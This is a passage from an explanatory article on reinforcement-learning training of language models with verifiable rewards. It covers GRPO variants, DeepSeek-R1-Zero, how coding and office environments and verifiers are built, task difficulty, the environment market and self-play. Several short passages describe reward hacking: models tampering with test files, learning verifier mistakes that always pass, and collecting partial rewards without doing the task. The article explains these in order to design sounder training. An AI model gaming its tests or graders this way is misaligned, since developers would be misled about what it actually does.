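| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The figures are the same for easy questions, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also learns nothing from 92% of its groups of eight attempts. A training pool therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, even if it still occasionally gets questions wrong.

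DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by keeping only groups with at least one correct and at least one wrong rollout. The developer still spends compute generating the groups that are discarded. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 rollouts, to get one usable group. Partial credit is another option. Lambert mentions setups that reward a program in proportion to the number of tests it passes, so eight failed programs can still receive different rewards.

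GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight. One correct rollout out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct rollout when seven out of eight succeed. The weight is large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all of them are equal. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so hard and easy questions count for less relative to questions of medium difficulty.

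### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with this update alone. It used a short prompt template to instruct the base model to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own tags. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither depended on how the model reasoned. *Reasoning Curriculum* later left out the format reward because such rewards can hinder exploration.

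R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose more than fourfold during training, from 15.6% to either 71.0% or 77.9%. The lower figure is from the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, and the higher one is from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and its most common answer counts. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are also the same in both, so DeepSeek probably measured the same model again rather than training a better one.

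The model's responses also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reviewed earlier steps. The reward did not depend on length, but if rollouts that included a check were correct more often, every token in them, including "wait", got a positive advantage more often.

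DeepSeek limited the length of each response, and at step 8,200 of 10,400 it raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Response length and scores both jumped. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off some responses before they reached an answer. So some of the 62-point gain came from allowing the model more computation per question rather than from better reasoning per token.

After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, an intermediate version of the later R1 model scored 59.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised this to 74.0%, and raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 57.5% to 63.5%. On Arena-Hard, which measures how well responses suit users, the score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The reward measured only success on reasoning problems, so training improved reasoning and did little for other abilities. Similarly, nothing in R1-Zero's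 reward discouraged it from mixing English and Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance.

### When the outputs lose their variety

Each update makes successful rollouts more likely, so later updates reinforce them more often. Other approaches become rare, including some that would also have worked. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens, 0.20 for a split of 95% to 5%, and zero if only one token is possible. Once a model writes nearly the same thing every time, all eight rollouts in a group succeed or fail together, and training stalls.

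Ordinary clipping can make this worse, because the limit is relative to a token's current probability. With ε = 0.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. A token above 83% can never reach its upper limit, which would be more than 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts the unusual choices that exploration depends on.

DAPO uses different limits for decreases and increases in a token's probability. The usual settings, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* also uses, are 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases. This small difference compounds over several batches. If a token starts at 1% and rises to the limit ten times in a row, it reaches 6.2% with the old limit of 0.2 and 11.8% with 0.28. The limit on decreases stays at 0.2, so rare tokens don't disappear any faster.

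DAPO also drops the penalty for moving away from a reference model and changes how tokens are weighted. GRPO averages over each rollout first, so a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth as much negative weight per token as one of 1,000 tokens, which only weakly discourages long, rambling failures. DAPO gives all tokens in the group the same weight. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes DAPO's asymmetric clipping as a default way to prevent entropy collapse and includes it in the starting algorithm for its experiments.

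### Unstable updates

In a large run, some chips generate rollouts while others update the weights. To avoid leaving either group idle, Khatri and colleagues send new weights to the generating chips while rollouts are still in progress, so the beginning and end of one rollout can come from different versions of the model. The updating chips may run up to eight steps ahead before they have to wait. This saves time, but the importance ratio matters more because more of the data is out of date.

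GRPO computes a separate ratio for each of the thousands of tokens in a rollout, but the reward belongs to the whole rollout, and this mismatch adds noise. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole rollout. This ratio compares how likely the current and old models are to write the full text. GSPO therefore clips whole rollouts instead of individual tokens.

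CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps the ratios for individual tokens but returns to the plain policy gradient, multiplying each token's contribution by its ratio, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose a token in a correct rollout has a ratio of 1.5 and the maximum is 1.2. The token would have no effect on the update under GRPO's rule with ε = 0.2, but CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2. Rare tokens are the most likely to exceed the limit, so with CISPO the model can keep learning from unusual steps that GRPO would ignore. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, GSPO and CISPO both reached clearly higher scores than DAPO's loss, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training.

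Instability can also come from the software rather than the algorithm. The generating software is built for speed and performs its calculations differently from the training software, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the ratio isn't exactly 1 even when the weights are identical, as it should be. An error of 0.1% hardly matters for one token. But if errors of that size all point the same way over 10,000 tokens, the two probabilities for the whole rollout differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out, and the difference is typically around 10%.

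MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities. To reduce it, MiniMax had both programs do that layer's calculations with more precise 32-bit numbers. Khatri and colleagues adopted this change and found that it considerably raised the performance their training could reach.

Very long rollouts can also destabilise training. Khatri and colleagues interrupt them by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning, and the model must then give its final answer. Other developers reduce the reward for rollouts that are too long.

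### One score for thousands of tokens

Even with these repairs, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose the model answers the prime-number question eight times. In four rollouts it lists the right primes, but in two of these it adds them incorrectly. In the other four the list is wrong. Two rollouts are correct, so the advantages are again +1.73 for the correct rollouts and −0.58 for the rest. In the two rollouts where only the addition is wrong, the tokens in the correct list get −0.58, the same as the tokens in the mistake.

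Over the whole group, the errors partly cancel out. The average advantage of a correct list is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4, or +0.58, while a wrong list always gets −0.58. Good steps become more likely because they appear more often in successful rollouts. Lambert similarly describes the process as making behaviours that correlate with correct answers more likely.

Working out which steps in a rollout mattered is called the credit-assignment problem. It takes many rollouts, and longer tasks make it harder. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information. In the median software engineering rollout at Microsoft AI, that bit was the only feedback on 249 turns.

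Process rewards address this problem by scoring each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version in which a second neural network, called a process reward model, assigns the scores. The algorithm normalises them across the group, as GRPO does with final rewards. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If a group has two rollouts whose steps score 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, the normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and +1, −1, −1. The advantages are +1, 0, −1 and −1, −2, −1. The second rollout's first step gets a negative advantage despite its good score because the later steps scored badly.

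Steps are hard to score reliably. A program can check whether a final answer is 77, but judging whether a step is sound usually requires another model. This reintroduces the exploitable errors of neural reward models. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, either for steps or for final answers.

Some methods from 2026 get information about individual tokens from a language model without training a separate judge. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* starts from the finding that a few tokens often determine the outcome. It first trains one copy of the base model with DAPO, then uses this copy to guide the training of a second. Wherever the second copy is much more confident in a token than the first, the method replaces that token with one from the first copy. It does this in only one rollout per group of 16, uses that rollout only if it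 is correct, and stops replacing tokens after 60 steps. The second copy reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps, but the developer must first complete a full reinforcement learning run to train the first copy.

Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. One copy of the model, the student, attempts a question. A second copy, the teacher, gets the same question and a correct solution, often one of the model's own successful rollouts. At each position in the student's attempt, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, without writing an answer of its own. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student begins a list of primes with 1, a teacher that has been given a correct list will probably assign that token a low probability, so training will make the student less likely to write 1 there.

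The teacher's probabilities don't measure correctness, however. If a student takes a valid route that differs from the solution the teacher has seen, training can push it away from that route. And if the model never solves the question, it has no successful rollout to show the teacher. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEPO, which handles such questions as STaR did, by asking the teacher for reasoning that leads to the stored answer.

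Shi and colleagues compared it with ordinary self-distillation and an improved form of GRPO that included asymmetric clipping. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, in percent, after the same training time:

| Task | GRPO, 1 hour | Self-distillation, 1 hour | SEPO, 1 hour | GRPO, 10 hours | Self-distillation, 10 hours | SEPO, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 48.0 | 66.4 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
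| Biology | 30.5 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| Physics | 59.5 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| Materials | 70.9 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| Tool use | 60.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.2 |

After an hour, ordinary self-distillation was ahead of GRPO on four of the five tasks, two of them by almost 20 points. After ten hours it was ahead only in chemistry and physics. A signal for every token speeds up early learning here, but GRPO, which uses a single score per rollout, catches up on most tasks. SEPO beat GRPO on all five, though by less than 2.5 points on every task except chemistry. Shi and colleagues report the best test score reached within each period, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate, so the smallest differences don't mean much. The model is also small, and the tasks are short compared with software engineering, where a signal for individual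 steps would be most useful.

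## How tasks, environments and verifiers are built

The prime-number question needs only a stored answer and a short checking program. For work on a codebase or a slide deck, the developer has to build a copy of the working environment so that every rollout starts from the same state, and then find a way to score the result.

### A coding environment

Many coding environments start from a bug that a programmer has already fixed. Suppose a public library has a function that calculates how many pages a list needs. It divides the number of items by the page size, rounds down and adds 1. With 25 items and 10 per page, it correctly returns 3, but with 20 items it also returns 3, which is one page too many. A user reports this, and a programmer submits a fix with new tests. On GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, such a submission is called a pull request.

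The pull request supplies nearly everything the environment needs. The developer takes the repository (the project's files and their history) as it stood just before the fix. The user's report becomes the task description, and the programmer's tests become the verifier.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes how this works. The company packs the repository and the software it depends on into a container image, which works like a frozen copy of a small computer. Each rollout gets a fresh container made from this image, so attempts at the same bug start from identical files and can't affect each other. The model has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It reads the code, edits it, runs it and checks the output, repeating these steps until it stops calling tools or runs out of turns, time or context.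 A grader then restores any test files the model has altered, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Afterwards the system deletes the container.

Microsoft AI runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix to find out which ones are useful. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it, like the one with 20 items, shows whether an attempt solves the problem. A test that passes both times, like the one with 25 items, shows whether an attempt breaks something that used to work. If a model only deletes "add 1", its code correctly returns 2 pages for 20 items but also returns 2 pages for 25 items, which is wrong, so the model gets no reward.

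The real fix is public, so the developer also has to keep the model from finding it. Microsoft AI deletes all later changes from the repository's history and cuts off or restricts internet access.

Few pull requests survive the whole process:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million |
| Accepted, fewer than 15 files, both code and tests changed, linked to a reported issue | 4.87 million |
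| Software builds and tests run | 2.08 million |
| At least one test fails before the fix and passes after it | 745,452 |
| Repeated checks in the training system give the right result | 265,617 |

About one pull request in 384 became an environment. In the last stage, an empty submission had to fail and the programmer's fix had to pass, each in several repeated runs. Almost two thirds of the candidates that reached this stage failed it. Some tests gave different results between runs, and others failed because the training machines had different time limits or network rules. Without this check, the model would have received many rewards unrelated to its work.

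A task with working tests can still be bad if its description is too vague. Some descriptions said little more than "fix things", so the model attempting the task had to guess what the hidden tests checked. Microsoft AI had a language model inspect the description, code and tests together and rewrite poor descriptions without giving away the solution.

Developers can also use the same bug to train a model to work with different tools. NVIDIA trained its model Nemotron 3 Super on GitHub issues with tool formats that match those of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this improved performance in all the agent programs NVIDIA targeted.

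### An office environment

ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The developer might pay a data company to build a clone of PowerPoint and to hire consultants and designers to write down what makes a good presentation.

Suppose the task is to turn a spreadsheet of quarterly sales into five slides for a company's board. The environment contains the cloned application, the spreadsheet and an empty presentation. No test can tell whether the finished slides are good, so the experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points:

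- Every figure matches the spreadsheet (4 points).
- The first slide states the main result (2 points).
- The slides explain why sales fell in March (2 points).
- Every chart has labelled axes (1 point).
- No slide has more than 40 words (1 point).

An ordinary program can count words. For the other criteria, a grading model receives the slides and the spreadsheet and marks each one as met or not met. A presentation that meets every criterion except the explanation for March gets 8 points out of 10.

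If the score is just a sum of points, a presentation with a false sales figure could still get 6 out of 10. Microsoft AI had a similar problem with well-written but unsafe answers, and solved it with a gate that gives any unsafe answer the minimum reward. For other prompts, the company ranks its criteria, and a less important criterion counts only if all rollouts in the group tie on the more important ones.

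More detailed rubrics aren't always better. Microsoft AI's grading model scores writing style 0 for major problems, 1 for minor problems and 2 for none. This scale worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt. The company thinks a coarse scale gives the grading model more room to interpret the criteria sensibly and makes it harder to exploit.

Some office work is easier to check because it changes a database. If the task is to move a customer's flight to Tuesday, a program can check that the new booking exists and the old one is gone. Microsoft AI builds such environments with simulated services, often giving the model more than 50 tools. It includes some tasks that require no tools, to discourage the model from calling them needlessly.

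### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers range from programs that accept only a complete formal proof to neural networks that estimate what people would like. Each can accept wrong attempts and reject right ones. In the following table, the strictest comes first:

| Verifier | How a wrong attempt can pass | How a right attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended problem | The proof is sound but not in the checker's formal language |
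| Unit tests | No test covers the mistake | A test demands something the description never mentioned |
| Answer match | A guess or faulty reasoning ends in the right answer | The answer has an unexpected form, or the stored answer is wrong |
| Rubric grader | The rubric omits something important, or the grading model overlooks an error | A good solution takes an approach the rubric did not foresee |
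| Trained verifier | The attempt resembles work that got high scores in training | The attempt is good but unlike the training examples |

How often these errors happen depends heavily on the tasks and on how carefully the developer has cleaned them. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, accepts practically no wrong proofs if the theorem is stated correctly, but it rejects every proof in ordinary language, however good. For unit tests, the closest figure to an error rate comes from Microsoft AI's last filter, which removed 64% of the candidates. The filter tried only an empty submission and the programmer's own fix, so it doesn't measure how often the tests would accept a plausible but wrong solution.

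For answer matching, Microsoft AI looked for errors in the questions and the stored answers. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so the company rewrote most multiple-choice questions to remove the options. It then had four models of different strengths attempt every problem several times. When the strongest model rarely agreed with the stored answer, a judge compared the stored answer with the model's most common answer, seeing the two in random order. Microsoft AI dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer, and otherwise kept it as a hard problem. The dataset has more than 5 million questions, over half of them in mathematics.

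Microsoft AI also measured a trained verifier, a reward model that learned from human preferences to rate responses from 1 to 5. The model gave a 3 or higher to 87.8% of the responses that a separate safety judge found to violate company policy, so using a threshold of 3 as a safety test would have produced a very high false acceptance rate. People can like a response that breaks a rule, so the reward model was mostly measuring something other than safety. Microsoft AI added the gate for this reason.

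The two kinds of error have different effects on training. Suppose a verifier makes random mistakes. It accepts wrong attempts with probability a and rejects right ones with probability r. Right attempts then earn an average reward of 1 − r and wrong ones an average of a. The difference between them is

1 − a − r

A perfect verifier accepts every correct answer and no incorrect ones, so the difference between its two acceptance rates is 1. With a false acceptance rate (a) of 2% and a false rejection rate (r) of 10%, the difference is 0.88. The learning signal is weaker but still favors correct answers, as long as a + r is less than 1.

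On hard tasks, rare false acceptances can outnumber correct solutions among the rewarded attempts. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right solutions and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 90 of the right ones and 198 of the wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model succeeds 50% of the time, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. False acceptances therefore matter most on the tasks where a developer hopes to teach the model something new. They do more harm if they aren't random, because a model can learn to repeat any mistake that always passes.

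### Verifiers for proofs and open-ended answers

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no final answer to match. Microsoft AI considers such proofs hard to verify without a stronger AI judge, so it rewrites proof problems as questions with an answer and drops those it can't convert. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier that reads the proof. Experts first scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to describe the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score.

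A verifier trained this way can give a bad proof the right score but invent the flaws it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether those flaws exist and justify the score. After DeepSeek added this check to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

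The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and it earned more reward for admitting a gap than for claiming that a flawed proof was complete. Using a lot of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are better evidence that training with the verifier improved the model's ability to write correct proofs, although the extra computation also contributed.

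For answers that aren't proofs, developers can break quality down into things that a program can check. *RLVR Beyond Math and Code* (Mitra, 2026) describes a method called RLVRR, which takes a good example answer and extracts the facts and key terms that a response should contain, along with features of its structure and format. Ordinary rules then check each response for them. Mitra reports that models trained this way clearly outperformed models given supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data, and also beat methods that use a learned reward model. A list of required points may work better than imitation because the model can phrase the points in its own way.

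Mitra also describes a method called Judge Code, in which a language model writes a small scoring program for each task. Writing these programs before training made the process more than twice as fast as using a generative reward model. Roughly speaking, training still improves the model if the program is right more often than wrong, which fits the formula above.

Mitra's sample program shows how such a rubric can go wrong. It scores product descriptions, giving one point each for the product's name, at least one of its key features, the price, a suitable length and two words from a list that includes "innovative" and "premium". A description that meets these criteria gets full marks even if it invents several features. The program measures length by splitting the text at full stops, so it treats the decimal point in a price of 49.99 as the end of a sentence.

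Mistakes in a reward function are easy to find by reading some scored examples. NVIDIA advises developers to run a new reward function on 50 to 100 outputs before training and compare the scores with their own judgement. It also recommends starting with a simple reward of 1 or 0. Developers can add partial rewards later, such as 0.1 for choosing the right tool or 0.3 for passing some of the tests, but too many can teach the model to collect partial rewards instead of doing the task.

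### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail gives GRPO no signal, so developers try to avoid using compute on such groups. Microsoft AI samples up to 128 rollouts per problem, starting with 16. It samples the other 112 only if 5% to 80% of the first 16 succeed, which means 1 to 12 rollouts. It then keeps the problem for that update only if 10% to 80% of all 128 succeeded. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, Microsoft AI usually stops after the first 16 rollouts.

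The company also penalizes long responses more heavily on easier problems. The penalty is proportional to both the length of the response and the model's success rate on the problem. For responses of the same length, the penalty is eight times as large on a problem the model solves 80% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. The model therefore learns to answer easy questions briefly but can still reason at length about hard ones.

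Other developers sort tasks before training begins. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA removed the questions that the model already answered correctly every time, then ordered the rest by difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes tasks in which a newer model must search American companies' financial filings. Stronger models first solve each task, and NVIDIA then uses it for either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, depending on its measured difficulty.

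Problems may not always need to be presented in a fixed order. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a model can progress from easy problems to hard ones even when they are mixed together, which they call an implicit curriculum. Each problem is a chain of steps, and longer chains are harder. The model already knows how to do each step but has to learn to apply the steps in the right order. It gets a reward only if the final result is right.

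The reason is easier to see with a simplified calculation. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability, and the model needs all of them to succeed:

| Success per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 3% |

At first, only the short problems produce useful rewards. Training on them makes the model more reliable at each step, which raises its success rate on problems with four steps, then on those with eight. By the time the short problems are too easy for the model to learn much from, longer ones are producing useful rewards.

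This fails if the difficulty jumps too far. In a pool with only 2-step and 32-step problems, the model would learn almost nothing from the long ones until its success rate per step was near 90%. By then it would solve 81% of the short ones, and Microsoft AI's filter would already be removing them. In the theory, training with such gaps stalls for a long time and then suddenly improves. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Progress was steady when the lengths were closely spaced, but with large gaps, performance on the longer multiplications didn't improve for long periods, and in some cases never did.

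The proof covers only a very small network and problems that all require the same skill. Real tasks can also be hard because they need knowledge that no easier task teaches, and a smooth range of success rates may not help with those tasks. Still, the result is a good reason not to train only on the hardest tasks available.

### How many rollouts, and how long they take

*Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21 environments and 37 datasets, which cover mathematics, code, science, safety, long documents, puzzles and tool use. NVIDIA puts the total at about 1.2 million rollouts. At 4,096 rollouts per update (256 prompts with 16 rollouts each), that would be about 290 updates. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used more than four times as many rollouts, but on a narrower set of tasks. NVIDIA found it had to train on all its environments together because training on one alone made the model much worse at other tasks. By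 October 2026, NVIDIA had doubled the number of rollouts per update to 8,192 to fit in a wider range of environments.

The number of rollouts says little about the cost, because some take far longer than others. Lambert's full list of Microsoft AI's one-day measurements covers a million rollouts:

| Task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
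| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive programming task takes 34 minutes in a single turn, so nearly all of that time must go into written reasoning. A software engineering task takes hundreds of turns, which average about 22 seconds each.

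Elapsed time can include long waits, because requests may wait in a queue while the system updates the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) therefore calculates working time by converting the tokens the model writes into seconds, at a fixed rate of 19 tokens per second, and adding the time its tools take to run. The tasks in that training run include building a database server, a chess engine and a C compiler.

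Long rollouts hold up an entire update if the system waits for all of them. NVIDIA trains software engineering in a separate stage for this reason. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) measured a system that waits for all rollouts and found that they took 49% of the time, or 58% with longer reasoning, even with no slow tools to wait for. Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to update the model.

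Rollouts can also get longer during training. *SWE-MILE* (2026) gave difficult software tasks more retries and reports that their share grew in the later stages. These tasks also took more turns and tokens. Making the training pool harder as the model improves therefore increases the compute needed for each attempt.

### The market in environments

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing sell environments and other training data to AI developers. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell about $500 million of training data, including environments, to Chinese developers. It found at least nine American companies with Chinese customers. According to data it obtained, Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Surge AI reportedly sells to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual revenue from China.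 These claims come from press reports and an anonymous source rather than company accounts, so the amounts are rough.

An environment is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, so vendors have a reason to sell the same one to several developers. A developer may have to pay four or five times as much to be the only buyer. Vendors also have a reason to sell quickly, because an environment loses value as models improve.

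Chinese developers reportedly like to buy the same environments as OpenAI and Anthropic because they can assume that these work. Many other environments don't work well. ChinaTalk mentions buggy clones and rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour, and a developer may discover such faults only after paying for both the environment and the rollouts.

Developers can get some tasks and environments without buying them. Microsoft AI bought science problems, programming problems and human preference ratings from vendors, but built its 265,617 coding environments from public code. NVIDIA has published most of the environments for Nemotron 3 Super, and *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a coding model on four public collections of packaged software tasks. Vendors can charge for what is harder to get, such as expert labour, application clones and private code. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend huge sums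 on companies' private repositories. The fixes in these repositories aren't on the public internet, so they are unlikely to be in a base model's pretraining data.

Customers may also begin to supply their own tasks. The Decoder's *Build 2026* reports that Microsoft lets companies use reinforcement learning to adapt its models to their internal procedures. Microsoft claims the adapted models match GPT-5.4 at a tenth of the cost.

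### Why tasks also have to be cheap to repeat

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that developers need both a reliable verifier and the ability to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, a property he calls grindability. His example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from an online shop, but in his view models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at mathematics and coding.

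The difference, Patel argues, is that a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of shops, email programs and messaging apps, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel considers repetition essential because models learn so little from each attempt. He estimates that they learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person. He also mentions other possible causes of the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the large amount of context that video takes up.

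Running attempts in parallel containers can save days. In Microsoft AI's figures, the median attempt at a software task takes 93 minutes, so 128 attempts at one task take 198 hours in total. They can all run at once in 128 containers. If they had to share one real account that allows only one session at a time, they would take more than eight days, and the developer would still have to undo the effects of every attempt.

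Software also lets a developer copy a half-finished attempt. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves the files and the model's context after each turn and can resume from any of these points, so the model can try a different next step without repeating the earlier steps. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports a gain from replaying parts of attempts in copied environments. After the same 40 hours on eight GPUs, the model solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GRPO. Replays took up about 40% of the computing time, but they helped more than using that time for additional complete attempts.

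Recent results in computer use fit Patel's argument, though they don't test it very well. Clauday's *Microsoft Research Quietly Open-Sources Orchard* reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on only 2,600 tasks, averaged 68.4% on three web-browsing benchmarks, which was competitive with browser agents from OpenAI and Google. This suggests that computer use doesn't need an enormous collection of tasks, though the task count doesn't show how many attempts the model made. Orchard is also built around a service that runs environments at scale, which Patel says the field has been missing.

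Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how a coding model was trained further in an Excel environment with a grader. Microsoft says that, according to user feedback, the resulting model is level with GPT-5.6 for at least part of the work, though this is the company's claim about its own product. Because Microsoft owns Excel, it can run as many copies as it likes for training, whereas an outside developer could not do the same with Amazon's website.

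Building clones may also get cheaper. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can write accurate copies of applications themselves. Microsoft AI already generates simulated services from plain-English descriptions and has made more than 150 environments with 130,000 tasks this way. But the model uses these services through structured commands rather than a screen.

A clone would be of little use for some work. Patel's examples include building a company, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events to see which decision mattered. AI developers are betting that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to such work.

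Recorded data can help in a few of these areas. *Avalon-M1* includes six betting environments, some of them apparently based on cricket, American football and tennis. If they replay past matches, a model can bet on the same season thousands of times and get a reliable score within minutes. This works because a small bet doesn't change the result of a match. Recordings are less useful for training a model to argue in court, because a lawyer's argument can change the result of a trial and no recording shows how the court would have responded to a different argument.

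## Models that write their own training problems

Good training problems take people a long time to write, and a model learns less from each one as it improves. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of five months of human work to build AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with tasks and tests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) predicts that building large, high-quality problem sets will become unsustainable as reasoning models advance, and adds that a model more capable than people might learn little from any problem people could set.

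Some researchers train models to write new problems at the right level of difficulty, a method called self-play, even though developers haven't run out of problems yet.

### The proposer and the solver

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Absolute Zero uses a single language model for both roles, with a different prompt for each.

Suppose the proposer gets a prompt containing a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It writes a short Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and supplies the list [3, 4, 8] as input. The system runs the function and discards the proposal if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package, or gives different outputs on two runs. This program passes and returns 12, which the system stores as the answer, so no person or model has to work it out.

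The system now has a program, an input and an output, and it can make a problem by hiding any one of them:

- If it hides the output, the solver has to predict 12.
- If it hides the input, the solver has to find a list that gives 12. The list [12] is also correct, because the verifier runs the function on the solver's list and compares the outputs.
- If it hides the program, the solver has to write one from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. The verifier also tests the program on examples that the solver hasn't seen, so memorising the visible ones doesn't help.

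The solver attempts the problem and the verifier scores each attempt. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward. An algorithm related to GRPO then updates the model for both roles. The valid problem goes into a store that supplies examples for later prompts, and the cycle repeats. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

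*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the two roles and calls the proposer a challenger. It trains the models alternately with GRPO. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains that each model stays fixed while the other trains.

### What the proposer earns

A proposer that earned a reward for every valid problem could keep writing trivial ones. If it earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could write impossible ones. Its reward therefore depends on how often the solver succeeds. In Absolute Zero, if s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

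1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

0, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

R-Zero has no stored answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If m is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2 × |m − 1/2|

before a deduction for repeating questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the same formula and notes that it is highest when m is one half.

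For a rate of 0.7, Absolute Zero's formula gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and R-Zero's gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The two differ most on hard problems:

| Rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

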